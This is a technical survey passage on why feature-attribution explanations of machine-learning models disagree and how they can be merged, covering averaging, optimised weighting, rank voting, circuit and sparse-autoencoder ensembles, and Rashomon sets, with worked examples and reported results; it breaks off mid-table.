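Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a more general account of why methods differ. They show that eight popular methods all approximate the model with a simpler, linear one near the input. If *f* is the model, *g* the linear approximation and *x*₀ the input, each method finds

$$g^* = \arg\min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\right]$$

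Here *ξ* is a random change to the input, and the loss *ℓ* measures how badly *g* imitates *f* on the changed input. The methods differ only in the changes they use, which Han and colleagues call the neighbourhood, and in whether *g* must match the model's outputs or its slopes.

| Method | Neighbourhood | *g* matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Points extremely close to the input | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | The input plus bell-curve noise | Slopes |
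| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | The input plus bell-curve noise | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | The line from zero to the input | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | The end of that line, next to the input | Slopes |
| LIME | Copies with features removed, weighted towards the original | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Copies with features removed, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Changes to one feature at a time | Outputs |

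This explains why some pairs of methods agree. SmoothGrad approaches the plain gradient as its noise shrinks to zero, and Integrated Gradients approaches gradient times input as its line shrinks towards the input. SmoothGrad and C-LIME use the same neighbourhood and give the same result on average. In the example above, fitting a straight line to the outputs of noisy copies also gives *x* a slope of 6.

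Neighbourhoods also matter for methods that remove features. Suppose a bank lends if either of two guarantors signs, and both have signed. Occlusion removes one signature at a time, which never changes the decision, so each guarantor gets a score of 0. The Shapley value also includes the case where both signatures are missing, and gives each guarantor ½. LIME gives each a score between 0 and ½, depending on how heavily it weights copies close to the original. Texts often contain such redundancy, because several words can indicate the same topic.

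Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, there is another where its maximum error is at least *d*, the smallest maximum error that any linear model could achieve over all inputs. This is because the explanation is itself a linear model, so its error must reach *d* for some input, and therefore in any neighbourhood that includes that input.

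The theorem rules out a single explanation that is best for every purpose, but it doesn't show that explanations fail in practice, because the input with the large error may be one that nobody would give the model. The theorem also rules nothing out when the model is linear, because *d* is then zero. The account leaves out some well-known methods, including Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation.

Logistic regression gives a rough idea of how much neighbourhoods contribute to disagreement between explanations. Its gradient has the same proportions everywhere, so moving or widening the neighbourhood can't change how a gradient ranks the features. Krishna and colleagues found that explanations disagreed about as much on neural networks as on logistic regression, or more. Where the levels were similar, baselines and multiplication by the input probably account for much of the disagreement.

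### Preprocessing and sampling noise

Most people rescale their data before training a model, and this can change an explanation without changing any prediction. The gradients of the loan formula are 1 for income, −2 for debt and 3 for years in the job, so years in the job ranks first. If the bank divides each feature by its standard deviation (15, 5 and 4, say), the gradients become 15, −10 and 12, and income ranks first. Gradient times input isn't affected by this rescaling, because each feature's value shrinks by the same factor as its gradient grows.

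Preprocessing can also change a baseline without anyone noticing. Pratama and Tseng subtracted the median from each numeric column and turned home ownership into 0/1 columns with one category left out. A row of zeros in their data therefore describes an applicant with median income and the omitted type of housing, whereas in the raw data it would describe a blank form. Software that uses zeros as its default baseline would give different attributions for the raw and preprocessed data, even if the models made identical predictions.

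Methods that rely on random samples, such as LIME, KernelSHAP and SmoothGrad, add noise of their own. Suppose two features have true attributions of 0.10 and 0.09, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the method will put the features in the wrong order 36% of the time. With 100 times as many samples, the standard error falls to 0.002 and the order is almost always right.

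Noise is unlikely to be the main cause of disagreement in the experiments by Krishna and colleagues, because they increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, or used far more than earlier work recommended. People who rely on default settings may see more noise. They can measure it by running one method twice with the same settings, since any difference between the two runs is noise.

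### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues also studied what people do when explanations conflict. They showed each of 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, five pairs of explanations for a neural network trained on COMPAS. In 68% of responses, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had picked the pairs to show strong disagreement, so this figure does not estimate how often methods disagree.

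When participants saw a disagreement, they could choose one of the two explanations or answer "it depends", which they did in 38% of cases. They chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was available, and gradient times input only 7.0% of the time. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

- In 33% of cases, they thought one method was better in general, for instance because its paper was newer or had more theory behind it.
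- In 32%, one explanation matched their intuition better.
- In 23%, they said that LIME and SHAP were better for tables.

Choosing between explanations by intuition is risky because people favor explanations that seem plausible, whether or not they are faithful to the model. If a model relies on a defendant's race, the explanation that reveals this may look wrong. Preferring SHAP for tabular data is better justified, since SHAP values have known mathematical properties, but a user may still need to know how sensitive the prediction is to a feature rather than how much the feature contributed to it.

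The researchers then asked how participants handled such conflicts in their own work. Of the 14 who had encountered them, seven followed personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software. Five had no clear way to decide, and only two suggested using a measure such as faithfulness. The paper reports that 86% of respondents used arbitrary rules or were unsure, but that is only 12 of 14 people.

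Han and colleagues propose a more principled test, which is whether a method can recover the model when the model is itself linear. The gradient passes this test on the loan formula because it returns the weights 1, −2 and 3. Koenen and Wright instead want the attributions for a linear model to be proportional to each feature's weight times its value. By that standard, the gradient is unsuitable for explaining an individual prediction.

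The two standards suit different users. An applicant who asks how much the score would rise if they paid off £1,000 of debt needs the weight, which gives an answer of two points. An applicant who asks how much their debt lowered the score needs the contribution, and also has to specify whom they are being compared with. If two methods share a target, a baseline and a neighbourhood, differences in those choices can't explain a disagreement between them. Two programs that estimate Shapley values with the same baseline should give the same numbers if they use enough samples, and if they don't, at least one of them has a fault.

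## Merging several explanations of one model

A user who can't choose between conflicting explanations could combine them. In their 2023 manifesto of open problems in explainable AI, Longo and colleagues propose a portfolio of explanation methods in which each method compensates for the weaknesses of the others. The methods would adjust to one another, as traders do in a market, until they converged on a majority view. Ideally, they would produce a list of hypotheses, each with a plausibility based on the methods' votes. If six of ten methods named income as the main reason for a refused loan and four named debt, income would get a plausibility of 60% and debt 40%.

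The manifesto doesn't specify an algorithm. Existing algorithms generally return one merged explanation, so a user would no longer see that four methods had selected debt. The vote also depends on which methods are in the portfolio. Adding three methods very similar to one that selected debt would reverse the result without adding much evidence.

### Two kinds of average

The simplest algorithm averages the explanations feature by feature. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, tested this on heatmaps, after rescaling each one so that its values added up to one. For *J* explanations, the merged value of feature *i* is

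$$\bar E_i = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} E_{j,i}$$

Their second algorithm gives less weight to features on which the methods disagree. It divides the average by the spread:

$$\frac{\bar E_i}{\sigma_i + \epsilon}$$

Here *σ_i* is the standard deviation of the methods' values for feature *i*, and *ε* is a constant that prevents division by a number close to zero. The table shows the results of both algorithms on the invented attributions A and B from earlier, whose average spread is 0.08.

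| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | −0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.25 | −0.35 | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Plain average | 0.325 | −0.325 | −0.025 | 0.075 | 0.05 |
| Spread | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.175 | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| Divided by spread, *ε* = 0.08 | 2.10 | −3.10 | −0.10 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Divided by spread, *ε* = 0.8 | 0.37 | −0.39 | −0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Features 1 and 2 tie in the plain average. Dividing by the spread puts feature 2 first, because A and B nearly agree about it. Its lead shrinks as *ε* grows, from 48% when *ε* equals the average spread to 6% when *ε* is ten times as large. Rieger and Hansen tried both settings and chose the larger one, so their second algorithm usually stays close to the plain average.

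### The error of an average

Rieger and Hansen justify averaging with an identity about errors. Suppose that a prediction has a true explanation *T*, and measure the error of each explanation by its squared distance from *T*. The gap between *T* and explanation *E_j* is the gap between *T* and the average plus the gap between the average and *E_j*. Squaring this sum gives

$$\|T - E_j\|^2 = \|T - \bar E\|^2 + \|\bar E - E_j\|^2 + 2\,(T - \bar E)\cdot(\bar E - E_j)$$

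Now average both sides over the *J* explanations. In the last term, *T* − *Ē* is the same for every explanation, and the differences *Ē* − *E_j* add up to zero, because the explanations lie around their own average. The last term therefore disappears:

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|T - E_j\|^2 = \|T - \bar E\|^2 + \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|\bar E - E_j\|^2$$

The members' average error equals the merged explanation's error plus the spread. The spread can't be negative, so the merged explanation's error is never larger than that average, and it is smaller whenever the members differ.

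A merged list can still have a larger error than the best list that went into it. If A is the true explanation, A's error is 0 and B's is 0.19, for an average of 0.095. Subtracting the spread of 0.0475 leaves an error of 0.0475 for the merged list. This is better on average than picking A or B at random, but worse than using A alone. If the truth lay halfway between A and B, each would have an error of 0.0475 and the merged list would have none. The user would see the same A and B in both cases, so they can't tell from the lists which case applies.

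The identity also holds for any *T*, even a list of random numbers, so it can't be used to show that a merged explanation is faithful. And it assumes that all the members estimate the same *T*. For the function *x*³ + 2*y* at *x* = 1 and *y* = 2, the gradient correctly measures sensitivity as (3, 2), and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero correctly measures contribution as (1, 4). Their average, (2, 3), is incorrect as a measure of either sensitivity or contribution.

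### Results for merged heatmaps

Rieger and Hansen merged five methods: the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. To score a heatmap, they divided the photograph into about 300 regions and replaced them, in order of importance, with an uninformative filling. A heatmap scored higher if the network's output fell faster.

| Network | Best single method | Plain average | Divided by spread |
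|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 78.7 (Grad-CAM) | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| ResNet101 | 77.8 (Grad-CAM) | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| ResNet50 | 80.9 (Guided Backpropagation) | 80.9 | 81.0 |
| VGG19 | 86.1 (Grad-CAM) | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Xception | 75.0 (SmoothGrad) | 76.7 | 76.7 |

The merged maps beat or matched the best member on every network, which is more than the identity guarantees. The margin was 3.4 points on ResNet101 and almost zero on ResNet50. The best single method varied by network. Grad-CAM was best on three networks but scored 3.2 points below the merged map on Xception.

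Averaging helped less on small pictures. Rieger and Hansen tested a simple network that reads handwritten digits by removing random sets of pixels and correlating the drop in output with the total attribution of the removed pixels. Guided Backpropagation did as well as the plain average. For pictures of clothing, both merged maps did better than the single methods. Rieger and Hansen suggest that explanations of simpler tasks and networks are less uncertain, so averaging has less uncertainty to remove. They also warn that the test is less reliable for digits, because making a pixel black changes the digit's shape.

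### Cancelling signs

Feature 3 ranks third in both A and B but last in their plain average, because its scores of 0.15 and −0.20 nearly cancel. The average is the same as if both methods had scored the feature near zero, although both gave it a fairly large score, with opposite signs. Cancelling also shrinks the averaged scores overall, so their absolute values add up to 0.80 instead of 1.

For photographs, Rieger and Hansen avoided the problem by keeping only positive values. They checked the methods that also give negative values and found that dropping those values made a negligible difference to the scores. The same step would ruin the explanation of the refused loan, because it would leave only years in the job, the one feature in the applicant's favour.

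Averaging absolute values keeps feature 3 in third place but hides that the two methods gave it opposite signs. For a table with few columns, it is easy to report how many methods gave each feature a positive or negative value next to the merged number. A reader would then see that feature 3 has one of each, while both methods gave feature 2 a negative value, meaning that it lowered the score.

### Weights that optimise a score

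A plain average gives a bad method as much influence as a good one. In *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024), Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues instead choose a separate set of non-negative weights, adding up to one, for every prediction. To choose them, the algorithm needs a score it can compute without knowing the true explanation, and the paper uses two such scores.

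Average sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. If *φ*(*x*) is the explanation of input *x*, and *ε* is now a small random change to the input, it is

$$\text{SENS} = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\,\|\phi(x) - \phi(x+\varepsilon)\|\,\big]$$

Lower is better. This is the sensitivity of the explanation, whereas a gradient measures the sensitivity of the model's output.

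Infidelity measures how badly an explanation predicts the effect of changing the input. If *I* is a random change, such as blurring some of the pixels, and *f* is the model, then

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\big[\big(I\cdot\phi(x) - (f(x) - f(x-I))\big)^2\big]$$

Suppose that *I* lowers the loan applicant's income by £1,000 and changes nothing else, and the score falls by one point. An explanation that lists the loan formula's weights (1, −2 and 3) predicts a fall of 1, so its error is zero. The contributions measured from the average applicant (−10, −8 and +3) predict a rise of 10, which gives a squared error of 121. Taken literally, the error formula favours explanations of what would happen if a feature changed. An explanation of how far each feature moved the applicant's score from the average can be accurate and still have a large error.

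Both scores are averages of squared errors (for sensitivity, once the distance is squared), which makes it easy to find the best weights. Take two explanations with average squared errors *a* and *b*, and let *c* be the average product of their errors. If the first gets weight *w*, the merged error is

$$w^2 a + (1-w)^2 b + 2w(1-w)c$$

Minimizing such a function when the weights have to meet simple conditions is called quadratic programming, and standard software does it quickly. If *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = 0, the plain average has an error of 1.25, which is worse than using the first explanation alone. The best choice is *w* = 0.8, which gives an error of 0.8. If the errors overlap enough that *c* = 1, the best choice is *w* = 1, and the algorithm drops the second explanation.

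Decker and colleagues prove that the error identity still holds when the weights are unequal and these measurable errors replace the distance from a hypothetical truth. The merged explanation's error equals the weighted average of the individual explanations' errors, minus a term for how much those explanations differ.

They tested the weights on 500 photographs with seven gradient-based methods. These are the results for VGG16:

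| Explanation | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Average of the seven single methods' scores | 0.81 |
| Plain average of the explanations | 0.596 |
| Average divided by spread | 0.582 |
| Guided Backpropagation, the best single method | 0.515 |
| Weights optimised for sensitivity and infidelity | 0.456 |
| Weights optimised for sensitivity | 0.424 |

As the identity predicts, the plain average did better than the typical method, but it did worse than the best individual method on four of the five networks in this test. The optimised weights did better than every individual method on all five.

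Depending on the photograph, most methods received anywhere from almost none of the weight to almost all of it. In some images, the algorithm combined different but sensible regions marked by several methods, and in others it ignored heatmaps that looked broken. A further test merged six versions of LIME that differed in how they divided the picture and how many regions they selected. The versions that selected few regions got more weight when the object was small.

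This flexibility makes explanations of different predictions harder to compare. If one applicant's explanation is mostly Integrated Gradients and another's is mostly SmoothGrad, debt may get a higher score in the first because the methods differ, rather than because of the applicants' debt.

### Weights judged by the score that chose them

An algorithm that picks weights to lower a score will naturally do well on that score. Part of the worry is luck, since the algorithm might fit the particular random changes it saw. Decker and colleagues chose the weights with 50 random changes and tested them on 200 new ones. They also prove a limit on the loss. With *k* methods and *m* random changes, the score of the chosen weights exceeds the best possible score by at most

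$$C\sqrt{\frac{4\log(16k/\delta)}{m}}$$

with probability at least 1 − *δ*. Using four times as many changes halves the limit. Adding methods raises it only slowly, so a large portfolio doesn't need a much larger sample. The constant *C* depends on how large the changes and errors can be.

The bound does not show whether the score is a good measure of an explanation's quality. An explanation that marked the centre of every picture would have a sensitivity of zero, the best possible score. Guided Backpropagation had the best sensitivity of the single methods on VGG16, and its heatmaps hardly change when a network's weights are randomised. Optimising for sensitivity alone could therefore favour a method because it responds too little to the model.

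Optimising one of the two scores can also worsen the other. On VGG16, weights optimised for infidelity gave a sensitivity of 0.644, compared with 0.596 for the plain average. On DenseNet121, weights optimised for sensitivity gave an infidelity of 2.678, compared with 2.604 for SmoothGrad alone. Optimising both scores together avoided these losses.

The paper's most useful test is one that the algorithm had not optimised for. The test removed the 10% of pixels that each explanation ranked highest and measured the change in ResNet18's confidence, where a more negative number is better. Weights chosen for sensitivity scored −3.36 and Guided Backpropagation scored −3.09, but weights chosen for infidelity scored −2.66. The last result is surprising because infidelity and pixel removal are both supposed to measure faithfulness. The gains from optimisation do carry over to other tests, but it is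 hard to predict which ones from the name of a score.

### Voting by rank

Ranks avoid the problem of different units, so very different kinds of explanation can be merged. In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) merged LIME, SHAP and Anchor. Anchor explains a prediction with a rule, such as "income below £32,000 and debt above £12,000", that nearly always leads to the same prediction. To turn the rule into numbers, they scored each feature by the share of the data that falls outside the rule's range for that feature.

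The algorithm has three steps:

1. Score each explanation on complexity, faithfulness (whether replacing a feature the explanation ranks higher changes the prediction more) and stability (whether the ranking survives noise in the data given to the explanation method).
2. Turn the three scores into one weight. A method called TOPSIS compares each explanation with an imaginary best one, which has the top score on every criterion, and an imaginary worst one. The weight is the distance from the worst divided by the sum of the two distances.
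3. Give each feature the weighted sum of 1/rank² over the explanations, and rank the features by the result.

The third step differs from a majority vote because squaring the rank makes first places count for a lot. Suppose three equally weighted explanations each rank ten features. All three rank debt second, while one ranks income first and the other two rank it last. Income gets a little over 0.33 and debt gets 0.25, so income wins even though two of the three explanations rank it last. Chatterjee and colleagues also tried Condorcet voting, which compares features pair by pair, but found that it worked less well overall.

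That conclusion depends heavily on their complexity measure, which considers only which ranks appear in the list, not which feature has which rank. Any two complete rankings of the same features therefore get the same score unless they contain ties. The merged ranking usually came first or second on this measure, but it came last with Condorcet voting. These results reflect how each procedure handles ties.

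Faithfulness and stability are more informative. SHAP alone was the most stable explanation on all five datasets, so merging it with LIME and Anchor reduced stability. The merged ranking often had the best or second-best faithfulness, but on one credit dataset, PAKDD2010, it came last in one test and tied for last in another, even though the aim was for it never to be the worst on any criterion. Each test used at most ten predictions, and most of the differences in faithfulness were not statistically significant.

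### Resistance to manipulated inputs

An attacker can change the heatmap that explains a prediction to one of their choosing by altering the image too slightly for anyone to notice, without changing the prediction. Rieger and Hansen (2020) propose averaging the heatmaps from several explanation methods as a defense in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*. Alterations designed to fool one method often have little effect on another, so a user who averages several is harder to mislead.

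In the earlier paper, Rieger and Hansen tested merging against an attacker who knew which methods the user would merge. Merging reduced the damage but was far from preventing it. Manipulating the image raised the correlation between the merged heatmap and the attacker's chosen one by 0.54 on average, compared with between 0.74 and 0.82 for single methods.

The protection also assumes that the attacker can't change the model. Rieger and Hansen note that changes to the network itself can mislead all the usual methods at once. One of their examples is a company that wants to hide discrimination in its hiring. Such a company usually controls its own model, so an auditor can't rely on averaging to expose the discrimination.

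### Merging maps of a model's circuits

The manifesto's portfolio would also include mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a network. A language model consists of many components that pass signals to one another along connections, called edges. One aim of mechanistic interpretability is to find circuits, which are small sets of components and edges responsible for a particular task, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

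A circuit localisation method scores each edge by its effect on the task. The direct approach replaces the signal on one edge with the signal from a counterfactual input, such as the same sentence with different names, and measures how the answer changes. Repeating this for every edge is very slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. Another approach, edge pruning, trains a mask that switches off as many edges as possible while preserving the model's behaviour. The benchmark paper *MIB* (2025) found that these two approaches, attribution and mask optimisation, outperformed the others.

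Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition that used the benchmark. It judges a circuit *C* of the full model *N* by

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here *m* is how strongly the model prefers the correct answer over the answer that would be correct for the counterfactual input, and ∅ is an empty circuit. Everything outside the circuit being tested receives signals from the counterfactual input. If *m* is 4 for the full model and −2 for the empty circuit, a circuit with an *m* of 2.5 has *f* = 0.75. A circuit with an *m* of 7 has *f* = 1.5, because it leaves out edges that lower *m*.

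The competition tested circuits of nine sizes and summarised the results in two ways. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve of *f* against circuit size, so higher values mean better performance on the task. The circuit–model distance is the area between that curve and 1, so zero means the circuits behave just like the model.

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) present the three merged methods they entered. The parallel version averages the edge scores from three gradient-based estimates. The sequential version uses one of those estimates as the starting point for edge pruning. The hybrid averages the three gradient-based sets of scores with the edge-pruning scores. Edge pruning gives unsigned values between 0 and 1, so they had to restore the signs before averaging. For the parallel version, the mean worked better than the maximum,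 which keeps an edge if any method selects it, or the minimum, which keeps it only if all do.

These are the performance ratios on the private test data, for two small models, GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5:

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single gradient estimate | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 |
| Parallel | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 |
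| Sequential | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| Hybrid | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 |

Averaging the three gradient estimates improved results on the two name tasks and worsened them on multiple choice, leaving the overall average unchanged. For multiple choice, Arad and colleagues list scores of 0.85, 1.16 and 0.77 for the three estimates, so the merged score of 0.79 is below their average. This doesn't contradict the error identity, because the performance ratio is not a squared error. Most of the overall gain came with edge pruning, which works differently from the gradient estimates.

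The gain is also narrower than the ratio suggests. A ratio above 1 means that the circuit favors the correct answer more strongly than the model does. On circuit–model distance, which is closer to what this field usually means by faithfulness, the hybrid and the single estimate both averaged 0.03, so merging found better sets of helpful edges without describing the whole model more accurately.

Another team in the competition noticed that an edge can help on some examples of a task and hurt on others, so they repeated the scoring on resampled examples and discarded edges whose sign was inconsistent. A similar rule for A and B would discard features 3 and 5. Arad and colleagues suggest that removing strong but erratic edges keeps a circuit closer to the full model. The team, which also changed how it selected edges, had very low distances on most tasks, but its distance for the larger Llama-3.1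 on multiple choice was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for an ordinary gradient estimate.

### Merging learned features

At each step, a language model represents its input as a long list of numbers called an activation. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned collection. Researchers call these patterns features, though they are directions inside the model and not parts of its input. People can often name what a feature responds to, such as legal terms or programming errors. Two autoencoders trained from different random starting values learn partly different features, so each gives an incomplete account of the model.

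Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, merge several in two ways. In naive bagging, they train autoencoders from different random starting points and average the reconstructed activations. If one autoencoder reconstructs an activation as the sum of *c_i* **f**_*i* and another as the sum of *d_j* **g**_*j*, the average is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i c_i \mathbf{f}_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j d_j \mathbf{g}_j$$

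plus a constant. This is a single sum over both collections with every coefficient halved. Averaging the outputs therefore amounts to joining the collections end to end. Unlike an average of heatmaps, it keeps every member's features separate, but eight autoencoders produce a collection eight times as long, with many near-duplicates.

The other method, boosting, reduces the duplication. The first autoencoder reconstructs the activation, and each later one reconstructs the error remaining after those before it. The merged reconstruction is the sum of their outputs. The first autoencoder tends to learn broad features and the last more specific ones.

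Gadgil and colleagues compared merged sets of eight with one large autoencoder that had the same total number of features. For Gemma 2-2B, a small language model, the results were:

| | One large autoencoder | Naive bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 94.8% | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| Stability | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Bagging and boosting both more than doubled stability, which is the average cosine similarity between each feature and its closest match in other training runs. Boosting also reconstructed activations better than the large autoencoder on the two other models tested, while bagging did worse there. Some of the gain in stability may come from the small size of the merged autoencoders, since small autoencoders tend to learn more general features, which are probably easier to find again.

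Duplicates matter when someone wants to remove a feature. Gadgil and colleagues took a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and had learned to rely on gender. They deleted the 20 learned features most closely related to gender and measured how much of the lost accuracy came back, where 1 would match a classifier trained on balanced data. For professors and nurses, all three scores were low, at 0.066 for boosting, 0.047 for the large autoencoder and 0.021 for bagging. Bagging probably did worst because its collection held more than 20 versions of the gender features, so some survived the deletion.

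## Merging explanations from several models

Equally accurate models can have conflicting but faithful explanations, especially when features are correlated. Suppose a bank wants to estimate applicants' true incomes from two records, the income on their tax return and the pay that reached their bank account. Each record contains a random error with a standard deviation of £2,000, and the two errors are independent. Model A uses only the tax return and model B uses only the bank account. Both have a mean squared error of 4 (in thousands of pounds, squared), so they are equally accurate.

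One applicant is £10,000 below average on both records. Measured from the average applicant, the attributions are:

| | Tax return | Bank account |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | −10 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | −10 |
| Average | −5 | −5 |

The average describes neither model. If the bank uses model A, correcting a mistake in an applicant's bank record will not change the estimate, although the merged explanation gives that record half the credit. But the average describes the data better than either model's own explanation, which makes one of the two records look useless even though both are equally informative about income.

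### The Rashomon set

The Rashomon set of almost equally good models takes its name from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same incident. The statistician Leo Breiman applied the name to models in 2001. For a family of models *F*, the set is

$$R(\epsilon) = \{f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon\}$$

*L* is a model's expected loss on new data, *f** is a reference model, usually the best one known, and *ε* is the drop in accuracy the user will tolerate. Nobody can list every neural network in such a set, so researchers usually train many models and keep those that do well on held-out data.

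Good models can also have different explanations when their features are unrelated. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) generated 10,000 credit scores from a linear formula with four independent features and trained several kinds of model on them, all with low error. The table gives the average size of each feature's Shapley value.

| | Credit history | Inquiries | Missed payments | Share of credit used |
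|---|---|---|---|---|
| True formula | 31.3 | 37.5 | 24.0 | 25.0 |
| Random forest | 29.6 | 35.8 | 22.4 | 24.0 |
| Support vector machine | 27.7 | 35.6 | 22.9 | 22.7 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 30.5 | 36.5 | 23.4 | 23.8 |
| Convolutional network | 35.4 | 37.8 | 25.4 | 22.6 |
| Recurrent network | 31.4 | 41.8 | 22.1 | 23.7 |
| Average of the five models | 30.9 | 37.5 | 23.2 | 23.4 |

Two of the five models rank the last two features in the wrong order. The average ranks them correctly, but only barely, and is about as close to the true values as the best single model, the multilayer perceptron. In practice, nobody would know which model was best, so the average is a sensible choice for someone who wants to learn about credit scores in general.

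### Measured differences between equally good models

Real data can produce much larger differences. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, trained models to identify which object in a street scene, such as a pedestrian, had caused a car's action. The features described the objects' motion and relative positions. The researchers kept every model that reached at least 95% of the best one's performance, which left all 100 of their boosted-tree models and 32 of 116 graph neural networks. They then used SHAP to rank the features for each scene.

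To compare so many rankings at once, they used Kendall's W:

$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

Here *m* is the number of models and *n* the number of features. A feature's total is the sum of its ranks over all the models, and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their mean. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical, and random rankings have an average W of 1/*m*.

| | Boosted trees | Graph networks |
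|---|---|---|
| Average W, all predictions | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Average W, correct predictions only | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Average W for random rankings | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The average Spearman correlation between pairs of models is (*mW* − 1)/(*m* − 1), which is about 0.31 for the boosted trees and only 0.04 for the graph networks. One graph network's ranking of the features is therefore almost useless for predicting another's.

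The higher values for correct predictions are harder to interpret because W tends to rise when fewer models are compared, and leaving out the incorrect models reduces the number compared. A single ranking always has a W of 1, and two unrelated rankings have an average W of 0.5. The smaller number of models may explain why W reached 1.00 for some scenes, and perhaps part of the increase from 0.07 to 0.14.

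Spieker and colleagues found better agreement on which features ranked near the top, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.6 to 0.9 among the boosted trees. But their correction appears to assume that each feature has an even chance of being in the top group. Under that assumption, models that each picked one of 42 features at random would have a kappa of 0.91, and models that picked five at random would have 0.58. High kappas for the first few features are therefore weak evidence that the models agree.

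Neural networks can turn out differently because of their random starting weights, the order of the training examples, or dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues separated these causes in a September 2026 preprint, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. On each of three tabular datasets and two image datasets, they trained 100 networks per source of randomness, varying that source and holding the other two fixed. They then used four attribution methods to identify each network's top features, and compared these features between pairs of networks that predicted the same class.

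On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally produced the least overlap between explanations. The differences between the three sources were smaller on images. Changing the starting weights also often made predictions disagree more, even though fewer of those networks were accurate enough to enter the Rashomon set. This happened despite the measure of disagreement, the share of inputs on which at least two models differed, which can only grow as models join the set. The size of a Rashomon set is therefore a poor guide to how much its explanations differ.

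### Averaging over different types of model

One response to these differences is to average the explanations of models that work in very different ways. *Beyond single-model XAI* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) does this with a neural network, a random forest and a k-nearest-neighbour model, which gives an input the most common class among its closest training examples.

Each model needed its own attribution method. For the nearest-neighbour model, a feature scored highly if the input was much closer on that feature to examples of the predicted class than to examples of the other class. The random forest's scores came from the splits that the input passed through in each tree. For the network, the researchers used DeepLIFT, which distributes the difference between the network's output and a baseline output backwards through the layers. They treated each model's scores as a vector,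 scaled the three vectors to the same length, and averaged them.

Vascotto and colleagues had only two classes, so when one model disagreed with the other two, they could reverse the signs of its attributions before averaging. The averaged list doesn't show this disagreement.

They used Spearman's correlation to measure how similar each explanation stayed when the input changed slightly. On a census dataset, the averaged explanations scored 0.75, compared with 0.61 for the nearest-neighbour model's, 0.89 for the forest's and 0.85 for the network's. On all five datasets, at least one single model's explanations were more stable than the averaged ones.

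They also tested whether stable explanations tend to occur where the three models make the same prediction. The average's AUC was between 0.50 (chance) and 0.61 on four datasets and 0.92 on the fifth, a cancer dataset. The 0.92 is based on only four patients about whom the models disagreed, and the random forest alone did equally well.

These results give little reason to prefer the average, and the design can't separate differences between the models from differences between the three attribution methods. Vascotto and colleagues also acknowledge that attributions with opposite signs can cancel out, as they can when merging explanations of a single model.

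### Averaging over independently trained boosted trees

Using one type of model and one attribution method avoids the second problem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) did this for gradient boosting in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*. Gradient boosting builds a model as a sum of decision trees, each trained on the errors left by the trees before it.

In the income example, the two records are almost equally useful to the first tree, so a tiny numerical difference decides which one it uses. If it uses the tax return, it removes part of the signal that the records share. Caraker and colleagues argue that both records are then less useful to the next tree, but the tax return keeps a slight advantage. Over thousands of trees, that advantage would concentrate the SHAP values on whichever record came first, an effect they call first-mover bias.

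Their method, DASH, has four main steps:

1. Train 200 boosted models separately with random settings. Each tree can use only a random 10% to 50% of the features, which makes different models rely on different members of a correlated group.
2. Keep the models whose validation score is close to the best.
3. From these, select up to 30 that differ most in the features they use.
4. Compute SHAP values for each selected model and average them.

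They tested it on artificial data with ten groups of five features, and repeated the whole procedure 50 times. Stability is the average Spearman correlation between the feature rankings from different repetitions. With a correlation of 0.9 within each group, the results were:

| Method | Stability | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| One large model with about 15,000 trees | 0.938 | 0.733 |
| Best of 30 single models | 0.958 | 0.613 |
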